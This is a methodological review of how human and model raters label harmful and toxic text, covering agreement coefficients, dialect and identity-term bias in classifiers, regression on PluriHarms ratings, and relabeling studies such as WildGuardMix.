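Pooling judgments across types of criteria can change an agreement coefficient by about 0.2. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, three clinicians judged whether responses met various criteria. Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 for all the judgments pooled, but only 0.43 when calculated for each type of criterion and averaged. The raters marked one type as met 90% of the time and another 5%. The pooled figure gives them credit for distinguishing these two types, even if they can't agree on which responses are the exceptions. The language models in the study showed a similar gap, with 0.73 pooled and 0.56 averaged.

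In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), untrained raters labeled texts from earlier studies without a pilot round or any discussion of disagreements. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, alpha was below 0.45 although raw agreement was above 85%. The researchers attribute the low alpha partly to the rarity of positive labels, but suspect that trained raters would have agreed more.

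The table sets out the main figures with the number of raters and the scale behind each.

| Source | Raters per text | Judgment | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 4 | Success of an attack, 0 to 4 | Fleiss' kappa 0.32 |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 | Type of disability | Alpha 0.86 |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 | Harmfulness of a prompt, 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.63 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2 | Harmful response, yes/no | Cohen's kappa 0.31 |
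| Kaur and colleagues | 4 | Toxic song segment, yes/no | Fleiss' kappa 0.65 |
| *The Body as Status* | 2 | Severity of a video, 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation 0.41 |
| Van Doren and Ford | About 16 | Harm of a response, 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.80 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 6 models | Safety of advice, yes/no | Alpha −0.04 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 2 | Harmful response, yes/no | Cohen's kappa 0.66 |
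| *EUDAIMONIA* | 2 | Breach of a rule, yes/no | Cohen's kappa 0.76 |
| *DistressBench* | 3 | Criterion met, yes/no | Fleiss' kappa 0.64 |

Van Doren and Ford's higher agreement in the last column could reflect differences in method rather than better raters than Anthropic's. Both studies used a five-point scale for attacks on chatbots. But Anthropic's formula gave no credit for near misses, and its four raters included the attacker. Van Doren and Ford used trained raters, described each point on the scale and pooled responses from four models that differed greatly in how often they gave harmful answers. Comparing the raters' consistency would require giving both groups the same transcripts and instructions and calculating the same coefficient for each.

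## Which features go with high harm scores

Raters who disagree about how harmful a text is may still react to the same features, such as a slur, a threat or a mention of children. To find out which features go with high scores, researchers compare the scores of texts with and without each feature. All the methods below measure association, so a feature can go with high scores without causing them.

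### Averages, correlations and word scores

The simplest method is to compare average scores, or the share of texts with a given label. Borkan and colleagues did this for Civil Comments, where raters had marked the identities mentioned in some of the comments.

| Identity mentioned | Comments | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% |
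| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% |

The toxicity rate is well above 8% for every group, including men and heterosexual people. Discussions of identity are probably more heated whichever group they concern, so the overall average is a poor baseline for any one group. It is fairer to compare groups with each other. Comments that mention homosexual people are toxic about twice as often as those that mention men. The groups also overlap, since a comment about heterosexual people may well mention homosexual people too.

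Correlations work well for features that vary by degree. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses the probability that a tweet is in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. A model estimated this probability from the tweet's words. The probability had a correlation of 0.420 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.355 with the label "abusive" in the Founta dataset.

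For a yes/no label, the correlation depends on how common the label is:

r = (difference between the two groups' feature means ÷ standard deviation of the feature) × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the label's prevalence. In the Davidson dataset, 77% of tweets are labeled offensive, so the square root is 0.42 and the offensive tweets score a full standard deviation higher on the dialect measure than the others. Only 6% of the tweets are labeled hate speech. The same difference of one standard deviation would give that label a correlation of just 0.23, so correlations with rare labels tend to look weak.

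Word association scores show which words are unusually common in harmful texts. One such score, pointwise mutual information, is

log₂(share of toxic comments with the word ÷ share of all comments with the word).

A score of 0 means the word is equally common in both, and each additional point doubles the ratio. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the shares for 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

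| Word | Toxic comments | All comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 2.3 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 0.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | −0.2 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | −1.6 |

In the test set drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the rate was similar in the training comments, about 58% of those containing the word "gay" were toxic (6 × 9.6%). The score for "bisexual" is much less certain because it seems to be based on a single toxic comment out of about 38 containing the word. A second toxic comment would have raised the score to −0.6.

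### Regression and mixed models

Toxic Wikipedia comments also tended to be short, so a word that people mostly use in short comments would get a high score even if it had nothing to do with toxicity. Regression deals with this by estimating the contributions of several features together:

rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error.

Each x is a feature, such as a comment's length or whether it contains a given word. The coefficient b₁ is the expected difference in rating between two comments that differ by one unit in the first feature and are the same in all the others. Features left out of the model, such as sarcasm, can still distort the coefficients.

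Raters are another source of distortion. If a rater who gives high scores to everything happens to receive most of the texts about crime, crime will look worse than it is. A mixed model adds a term for each rater:

rating of text i by rater j = b₀ + b₁x₁ᵢ + b₂x₂ᵢ + … + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here uⱼ, called a random intercept, is how far rater j's scores lie above or below the average rater's, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The model estimates the spread of these intercepts along with the coefficients. A single intercept can't represent a rater who is strict about drugs but lenient about insults. That would require a separate coefficient for each rater, or terms that combine features of the rater with features of the text.

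### What raised ratings in PluriHarms

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, used a mixed model to study ratings of requests to a chatbot. To get borderline requests, they took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write eleven versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. In a series about guns, the user asks how to buy one legally in the mildest version, whether private sales are really untraceable in a middle one, and for a guide to smuggling in the last. The researchers then used a search algorithm to pick 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, aiming for 64% to come from the middle three harm levels.

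Other models then extracted the features. SafetyAnalyst, a safety model, listed 16 kinds of harmful action and 7 kinds of harmful effect that could follow from answering each prompt. A model called KALEIDO listed the values, rights and duties at stake, which the researchers grouped into 39 categories, such as the right to education.

One hundred people in the United States rated the harmfulness of all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, assuming the chatbot would answer helpfully and accurately. The scale ran from asking about the weather in Seattle (0) to asking how to traffic children (100). Li and colleagues excluded eight other participants who failed attention checks. On six additional prompts with obvious answers, the raters averaged 92 for the harmful ones and 7 for the harmless ones. Their average ratings of the main prompts matched DeepSeek's intended levels only loosely, with a rank correlation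 of 0.59.

The researchers selected features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and drops features that add little. It kept 42 features, 36 of them statistically significant. Child harm, self-harm and criminal activities went with higher ratings, as did several duties and rights concerned with fairness. Psychological harm, social harm, and cultural diversity and inclusion had negative coefficients.

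A negative coefficient for psychological harm doesn't mean that raters found it harmless, or even that prompts with this feature had low ratings. Suppose 100 prompts have these average ratings:

| | Psychological harm | No psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 60 (40 prompts) | 70 (10 prompts) |
| No crime | 30 (10 prompts) | 40 (40 prompts) |

Prompts with psychological harm have an average score of 54, compared with 46 for the others, because psychological harm mostly occurs together with crime. But prompts with psychological harm score 10 points lower than the others both among prompts that involve crime and among those that don't. A regression on both features would therefore give psychological harm a coefficient of −10 and crime a coefficient of +30.

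A model that has to list possible harms can find a psychological one in almost any prompt, so the psychological-harm feature in PluriHarms may mark prompts for which the model found nothing more concrete. DeepSeek's intended harm level was also a candidate feature. If the lasso kept it, the other coefficients compare prompts that DeepSeek wrote to be equally harmful. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible risks than to psychological or institutional ones. The coefficients fit this explanation, but they would also fit a feature extractor that lists psychological harm too readily.

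The significance tests are less convincing than one would expect from 15,000 ratings. The model has a random intercept for each rater but none for each prompt, so it treats 100 ratings of one prompt as 100 separate pieces of evidence about that prompt's features. If a prompt has unusually sinister wording, all 100 ratings rise together. If such unrecorded differences between prompts made up 10% of the variance in ratings and disagreement within prompts made up 50%, the true standard errors would be about four times as large as the model's. With only 150 prompts to support 42 coefficients, the weaker coefficients could be due to chance.

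### How much the features explain

The prompt features explained 27% of the variance in individual ratings. In a separate model, rater traits such as education, politics and experience of online toxicity explained 2%, or 7% when the model also included combinations of traits. This is good evidence that the prompt matters more than the measured traits. Raters may still often disagree, because people with the same education and politics can rate the same prompt very differently.

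The 27% also understates how well the features account for a prompt's average rating. A prompt feature is the same for all 100 raters, so it can't explain any of their disagreement about that prompt. To estimate how much a linear model could explain from the prompt alone, Li and colleagues replaced the named features with up to 70 numerical summaries of a language model's internal activity while it read the prompt. These explained 39% of the variance. Some differences between prompts may not follow a linear pattern, so 39% is a lower bound on the share of variance that lies between prompts, although Li and colleagues call it a practical upper bound. If that share were 45%, the named features would account for 60% of the variance in the prompts' average ratings (0.27 ÷ 0.45).

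The 27% figure may also be too high, because the researchers fitted and assessed the regression on the same 150 prompts. Even 42 columns of random numbers would explain about 28% of the differences between 150 averages. The lasso's shrinkage reduces this problem, but new prompts would be a better test. Choosing borderline prompts has the opposite effect and lowers the figure, because a sample with more plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests would have larger differences for the features to explain.

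### Predicting individual raters

Li and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict the ratings. They adapted the models on 100 prompts, using either the average ratings or one rater's ratings, and tested them on another 50. The table gives the average error against individual raters' scores, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Model | Not adapted | Adapted to averages | Adapted to each rater |
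|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| SafetyAnalyst | – | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| WildGuard, probability of harm | 36.4 | – | – |
| WildGuard, yes/no | 40.3 | – | – |
| Random numbers | 38.6 | – | – |

When limited to yes-or-no answers, WildGuard, a model built to detect harmful prompts, did worse than random numbers at predicting raters' harm scores. This is partly because each answer counts as either 0 or 100. If a rater gives a prompt 40, "harmless" is off by 40 points and "harmful" by 60, even though either might be a sensible filtering decision.

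Showing GPT-4.1 the average ratings barely helped, but showing it a rater's own ratings reduced the error by about a quarter. When a model makes the same prediction for all 100 raters, part of its error comes from their disagreement. Li and colleagues attribute the gain from individual ratings to differences in how people weigh particular harms. Much of the gain could also come from differences in how raters use the scale, with one seldom going above 40 and another seldom below 60. An average rating adjusted for each rater's usual level would be a useful baseline for separating the two explanations.

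### Identity terms

Some features go with high scores for reasons that have little to do with harm. Dixon and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared mostly in attacks in the training data, so the classifiers learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

Identity terms can go with high harm scores even when raters label comments correctly. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a similar problem, where an audit found that the labels on comments with identity terms were correct and that most of those comments were toxic. Toxic comments can't be the majority for every identity term in the Wikipedia data, because the published shares imply that only about 11% of comments with the word "black" were toxic. But it is plausible that identity terms are generally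 more common in toxic comments, since people who attack a group usually name it.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen so that comments containing each identity term would be toxic no more often than comments of the same length overall. On 77,000 artificial test sentences, the probability that a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding random passages instead lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

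Borkan and colleagues later compared two versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective, the second of which included this correction. They measured the probability that a harmless sentence with an identity term scores lower than a toxic sentence without it. For "homosexual", this was 0.43 in the first version, so the harmless sentence usually scored higher. The probability rose to 0.91 in the second version, and for "gay" it rose from 0.57 to 0.84. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, which the correction had targeted.

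Raters can also contribute to these associations. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* compared separate models trained on labels from different groups of raters. The model trained on African American raters' labels was less biased against the word "muslim" than the one trained on a control group's labels, but more biased against "gay" and "queer".

### African American English

Classifiers trained on the labels reproduced the correlations that Sap and colleagues found between dialect and labels. A classifier trained on the Davidson dataset wrongly labeled as offensive 46% of harmless tweets in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English (English typical of mostly white areas). For a classifier trained on the Founta dataset, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%, respectively.

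*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* reports a similar test with five datasets. The researchers trained a classifier on each and ran it on tweets by people who mostly used one of the two dialects. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a common sexist insult. The table shows the percentage of tweets that received each label in four of the datasets.

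| Dataset and label | All tweets: African American English | All tweets: white-aligned | With the insult: African American English | With the insult: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 92.5 | 96.8 |
| Founta, hate speech | 11.1 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Waseem, sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 96.3 | 94.4 |
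| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 9.1 |

Most of the gaps shrink when every tweet contains the insult. But the Davidson classifier calls almost all such tweets offensive, so its rates for the two dialects can hardly differ. The insult explains only about 1.2 of the 10.8 percentage points in the overall gap, because it appears in just 1.7% of the tweets in African American English and 0.5% of the others. The researchers expect that other, more innocuous features of the dialect also raise the scores. But they had no harm labels for the tweets, so they couldn't rule out that one set contained more abuse.

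Sap and colleagues provide stronger evidence about raters because they varied what raters were told about the same tweets. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five ratings of each under three conditions. One group of raters saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the average ratings of tweets in African American English, with "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

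| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Does it offend you? | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The share of "yes" answers to the first question fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when raters were given the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were given the race. On the second question, only the effect of race was statistically significant. Since the words of the tweets didn't change, missing context must explain part of the original ratings.

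The experiment doesn't establish that the lower ratings are correct. Three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling raters about an author's background can sometimes reinforce their biases. According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), classifiers could learn to link the dialect with abuse even from perfect labels, just as they did with the word "gay".

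### Whether these associations persist

Harm scores from recent language models still vary with dialect. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both Standard American English and African American English and had 19 models label them. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 also rated those versions angrier, by an average of 15 points. With only 20 pairs, the size of the gap could depend heavily on the messages chosen, but its direction was nearly the same across models from nine organizations. Because the two versions of each message had the same content, this is a cleaner test of dialect than the earlier comparisons of tweets, which might also have differed in what they said.

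Two studies found related problems in other kinds of model. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave texts in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as texts in Standard American English, and an "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. Such ratios can exaggerate a difference when both scores are close to zero. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examines reward models, which score possible answers while a chatbot is being trained. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English and frequently gave the mainstream version of a text a higher score.

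The problem has changed more for identity terms. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent language models on HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences. They used 421 templates whose versions for seven groups differed only in the group's name. With these templates, differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared. The differences in the full collection came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck covers for only some of the groups. With only 96 harmless templates, the test could have missed a gap of a couple of percentage points.

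Wang and Song found a clearer problem in the opposite direction. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed 32 of 325 hateful sentences about women (nearly 10%), but only about 1.5% of the same sentences about other groups. When the models missed a sentence about women, they often explained that it expressed personal dislike or concerned one individual. For the same sentence about another group, they usually cited the group's protected status. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not close the gap. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but the difference in the labels doesn't depend on them.

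Older or smaller models still flag harmless mentions of identity. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives an example in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found fairness problems in four commercial moderation services, but more notable problems with robustness, meaning that small changes to a text could change the result. So the best recent models seem much less likely to flag harmless mentions of identity, but the tendency to rate African American English as more toxic remains.

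### When a correlation misleads

Selecting posts by keyword can create an association that doesn't exist on the platform. Suppose 10% of posts contain a swear word and 10% mention an identity group, independently of each other. Posts with a swear word are toxic 40% of the time and the rest 5% of the time, whether or not they mention a group. The overall toxicity rate is then 8.5%, both for posts that mention a group and for those that don't. Now suppose a dataset includes only posts with a swear word or an identity term. The posts that mention a group are still toxic 8.5% of the time, but all the others contain a swear word, so 40% of them are toxic. In this dataset, mentioning a group appears to make a post much less likely to be toxic.

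Keyword searches can also overrepresent one dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* explains that African American English is overrepresented in the Davidson dataset because some of the search terms are especially common in that dialect. A correlation found in such a dataset applies to the posts the search returned and could be quite different among all tweets.

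Another false finding comes from correlating a score with the labels used to compute it. The hate speech score in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus combines ten labels, including ones for insults and violence. Ten unrelated labels of equal variance would each have a correlation of 0.32 with their total (1 ÷ √10). If the labels had correlations of 0.5 with one another, each would have a correlation of 0.74 with the total. Insults are therefore guaranteed to "predict" the score. Leaving the insult label out of the total lowers the 0.74 to 0.67, but doesn't fully remove the problem, because the same people gave all ten ratings, and someone annoyed by a comment may rate it higher on everything.

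Scores from an outside source are more informative. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* reports that its hate speech score correlated at 0.66 with toxicity scores from Jigsaw's classifiers and at 0.42 with their identity attack scores. The classifiers were trained on other people's ratings, so the way the hate speech score was calculated did not guarantee a correlation.

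Using a model to label features can cause a subtler kind of circularity. In Törnberg's data, switching from Standard to African American English lowered the share of texts that models labeled professional by 77 percentage points, and the share they attributed to an educated speaker by 69. In a dataset split evenly between the two dialects, a model with these average gaps would produce a correlation of at least 0.53 between the two labels (0.77 × 0.69), even if the labels were unrelated within each dialect. A researcher could mistake the effect of dialect on the model's labels for a link between professional tone and education.

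The features in PluriHarms carry a similar risk. If SafetyAnalyst lists more crimes whenever a prompt sounds sinister, its crime feature partly measures how harmful the prompt seems, which is also what the human raters were judging. Labeling features with a model can also hide real associations. For example, Hy4 Preview would be a poor choice for labeling whether a text attacks a protected group, because it would leave out some attacks on women. Having people label the features of a sample of texts, without seeing the harm ratings, would help catch both problems.

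Unreliable labels usually make correlations look too weak. If the errors are random,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the label × reliability of the feature).

If the true correlation between a feature and the harm score is 0.6, the score's reliability is 0.5 and the feature is measured without error, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.42. If the feature's reliability is only 0.8, the observed correlation falls to 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. Random errors in a numerical harm rating make a regression coefficient less certain but don't bias it when it is expressed in the rating's own units. Errors in a feature usually bias it, and can shift some of that feature's effect onto related features.

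This correction can change which dataset appears to have the stronger association. Sap and colleagues collected new ratings without any information about dialect, and these correlated with the original labels at 0.59 in the Davidson dataset and 0.33 in the Founta dataset. If those figures are used as the labels' reliability, the correlation with dialect rises from 0.42 to 0.55 in Davidson and from 0.36 to 0.62 in Founta. These estimates are rough, and probably too high, because the new raters answered different questions from the original ones. The formula also assumes that rating errors are unrelated to the feature. If raters tend to misread African American English as offensive, that shared error is already part of the observed correlation, and the correction would enlarge its effect.

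## What happens when the same texts are labelled again

A text's label can change because a rater made a mistake, a different person rated the text, or the question changed. All three explanations are usually possible when new raters relabel an old dataset. When the same raters answer the same question again weeks later, any change comes from their own inconsistency. If researchers randomly assign raters to different instructions, a large difference between the groups most likely comes from the instructions.

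### New labels for WildGuardMix

WildGuardMix is a dataset of prompts labeled harmful or safe, used to train models that screen requests to chatbots. *Paved with True Intents* describes how six university students relabeled some of its hardest prompts in October 2025. To find these, the researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English prompts, ran them on the rest, and kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65.

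The students saw neither the original labels nor each other's answers. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to "safe" or "harmful". The researchers dropped 222 of the 1,946 labels, mostly because a student had marked the prompt as nonsensical or too ambiguous. This left 1,724 labels on 1,275 prompts.

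The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. Writing down what the user wanted may have helped the students recognise the disguised purpose.

However, the students also disagreed with each other. The kappa of 0.55 mentioned earlier comes from the 225 prompts that more than one of them labeled. At that kappa, two students would disagree on about 22% of prompts if about half the labels were "harmful". The original labels differed from the students' only slightly more often, on 27.5% of prompts, so most of those differences can't be counted as errors in WildGuardMix. The 27.5% figure also doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers chose prompts that were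 hard for their classifiers.

To test whether the new labels were more useful, the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the model flags. The score was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 when the training data also included the students' descriptions of intent. Each gain is about the size of the standard deviation, 0.010, that the researchers found when they repeated another training method ten times with different model-generated examples. These small gains suggest that the new labels are more useful, but they are weak evidence that the original labels were wrong.

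### Comparing two pools of raters

To interpret a changed label, a dataset builder needs to know how much the raters in each pool disagree among themselves. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) proposes a coefficient for this, called cross-kappa (κₓ). It has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, but pairs each rating from one pool with a rating from the other. With one rating per item in each pool, κₓ equals Cohen's kappa.

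Raters who can't agree within their own pool will not agree with another pool either, so a low κₓ could just reflect noisy ratings. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the geometric mean of the kappas within the two pools:

normalized κₓ = κₓ ÷ √(κ of pool A × κ of pool B).

This correction for unreliability is the same one used for correlations. A value near 1 means the two pools differ no more than two samples from a single pool would.

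Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion | Pools | Kappa within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

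For awe, agreement was poor within both cities, but the two pools of raters tended to pick out the same videos. For contentment, raters agreed fairly well within each city but not at all between the cities. A dataset builder who had hired raters in only one city would have seen a respectable kappa for contentment and missed the disagreement between cities. The same could happen with harmful text if one pool flagged every swear word and another flagged only attacks on groups.

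Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters relabel a random sample of a dataset, with at least two ratings per item so that agreement among these raters can be measured. Wong and colleagues have not yet worked out confidence intervals for the coefficient or studied how it behaves when one label is very rare, as is usual with harmful text.

WildGuardMix has only one original label per prompt, so the reliability of those labels is unknown. The kappa between the original labels and the students' labels can't be much above 0.45. If the original labels were as reliable as one student's, the normalized kappa would be at most about 0.82, which suggests that both sets of labels reflect much the same idea of harm.

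### New raters with a different definition

In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between old and new labels. They needed test data in English, French and Greek that fitted the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people for who they are but not ordinary insults. They took 1,600 tweets from existing datasets and recruited 18 people from organizations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. Three of them labeled each tweet "yes", "no" or "unsure".

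| | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Alpha among the new raters | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Original label matches the new majority | 66% | 57% | 72% |
| Original label matches, where the new raters were unanimous | 71% | 58% | 76% |

The French raters agreed with each other the most, but their labels matched the original labels the least. About half the French tweets were hateful by the new labels, so random labels would also have matched about half the time. Leaving out the tweets the new raters disagreed on hardly improved the match, so borderline cases can't explain the mismatch. Either many of the original labels were wrong, or the original raters had answered a different question.

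Liartis and colleagues attribute much of the gap to different definitions. The Greek dataset was built for offensive language, so its raters flagged insults that the new definition leaves out. In English, the original labels matched the new ones 74% of the time when the researchers counted borderline tweets as harmless, but only 53% when they counted them as hateful. This suggests that the original English raters had a narrower idea of hate speech. The researchers are less clear about French. They describe the original definition as narrower than the new one, but say elsewhere that the dataset flags aggressive tweets that the new definition would exclude.

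Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, show more directly how the question asked affects how often new labels match the originals, because the same people answered several questions about the same texts. The five researchers labeled 100 random texts from each of three datasets, although only three of the researchers labeled those from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Under a strict reading, they counted a text as offensive if it contained an offensive word. Under a relaxed reading, they judged what the text meant. Under a third, they imagined that its author belonged to the group it mentioned. The table shows how often their majority label matched the original.

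| Dataset | Strict | Relaxed | Author from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 77% | 80% | 78% |
| Civil Comments | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 54% | 86% | 84% |

Many offensive posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus contain no offensive words. One example is a joke that compares a girl to a washing machine. When the researchers relabelled posts strictly, based on wording, their labels matched the originals 54% of the time, barely more than the 48% expected by chance. When they judged the meaning instead, the match rose to 86%. Anyone who saw only the strict labels might have concluded that nearly half the original labels were wrong.

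The high figures for Civil Comments are not very impressive, because only nine of the 100 comments were originally labeled toxic. A rater who called every comment harmless would have matched 91% of the labels. The published counts imply that only four of those nine still counted as offensive under the relaxed reading.

In *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues relabeled texts from existing datasets under alternative definitions. Agreement between raters remained very inconsistent whichever definition they used, so choosing a different definition doesn't by itself make labels reliable.

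### The same raters, weeks later

Researchers rarely ask raters to label the same text twice. *Consistency is Key* reports a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers. The search found 56 that measured how well raters agreed with themselves, and only one of those was about abusive language. Most of the 56 repeated the texts within a single session, when raters could still remember their answers.

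Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had native German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 texts twice, two to eight weeks apart. Half the texts were in English and half in German, and in the second round half of them appeared in the other language. The raters had a one-sentence definition of hateful speech and one example each of a hateful and a harmless text. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, 22 passed all the attention checks.

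These 22 raters gave the same answer both times for 74.5% of the texts on average, with a kappa of 0.49. Changing the language did not make them less consistent, as they repeated their answer for 77% of the texts that switched language and 72% of those that didn't. Consistency also did not fall any further between two weeks and eight, although few raters waited the longest.

The least consistent rater repeated only 20% of their answers, far fewer than someone tossing a coin would. The attention checks could easily have missed a problem with this rater, because they were all clear examples of hate speech and anyone who called everything hateful in one round would have passed. Without this rater, the average would be about 77%, so one person doesn't explain the result.

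The 74.5% also helps to explain why raters disagree with each other. Suppose that rater 1 would flag a text with probability p₁ on any given day, and rater 2 with probability p₂. If their answers on different days are independent, then

chance that they disagree = average chance that each contradicts themselves + (p₁ − p₂)².

The last term is the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between the two people. Abercrombie and colleagues' raters disagreed with each other on 35.8% of texts and with their own earlier answers on 25.5%, which leaves about 10 percentage points for lasting differences.

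*Consistency is Key* reports the same two measurements for four tasks. Sixteen people in the United States labeled 50 texts for each task and labeled the same texts again after two weeks. The researchers had chosen texts on which the original raters disagreed.

| Task | Disagreed with another rater | Disagreed with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 36.4% | 30.8% |
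| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% |

Even for these disputed texts, only about 6 points of the disagreement over offensiveness seem to come from lasting differences. This is surprising, because researchers usually treat offensiveness as a matter of opinion and the last two tasks as more objective. Raters contradicted themselves about as often on whether one sentence follows from another. But the sample is small, with 16 people and 50 texts. Raters who remember their first answers will also look more consistent than they are, while those who change their minds will count as inconsistent.

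*Consistency is Key* also tests its proposal that the two measures together can distinguish differences in belief from difficult texts. Two researchers read each text and classified it as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. Their classifications did not predict the measures. But the kappa between the researchers was only 0.26 for the offensive-language texts. The test could therefore have failed because the categories are too hard to apply, and the proposal remains plausible but unproven.

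In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, 88.4% of majority labels stayed the same when the texts were labelled again. If all 22 raters had shared the same view of every text, occasional slips would almost never have changed the majority, so the labels that did change probably belonged to texts on which the raters were closely divided. Majority labels are likely to be less stable with the usual three to five raters per text.

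Trained raters can be more consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study of abusive language in which closely supervised experts agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89. Arhin and colleagues relabeled the texts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus at least a week after first labeling them. The two who had used a single label repeated 91% of their answers, and the three who had used all three readings repeated 86% to 89%. All five had written their own guidelines, so their results show what is possible rather than what a dataset builder should expect.

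### Raters sort their own disagreements

When a second answer differs from the first, the difference alone does not show which is right. The English-language raters of ToxiREX tried to determine this in their review. They distinguished errors, compatible answers, different but defensible interpretations, and answers they could not reconcile. The table gives Schouten and colleagues' results for three questions and for the implication as a whole. Where several causes applied, it counts only the one in the rightmost column.

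| | Identical from the start | Error | Compatible answers | Different interpretations | Unreconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the implication positive, neutral or negative? | 55% | 21% | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Is it about a situation, a quality or a behavior? | 38% | 11% | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Is it about the past, present or future? | 34% | 4% | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| The implication as a whole | 4% | 6% | 32% | 36% | 22% |

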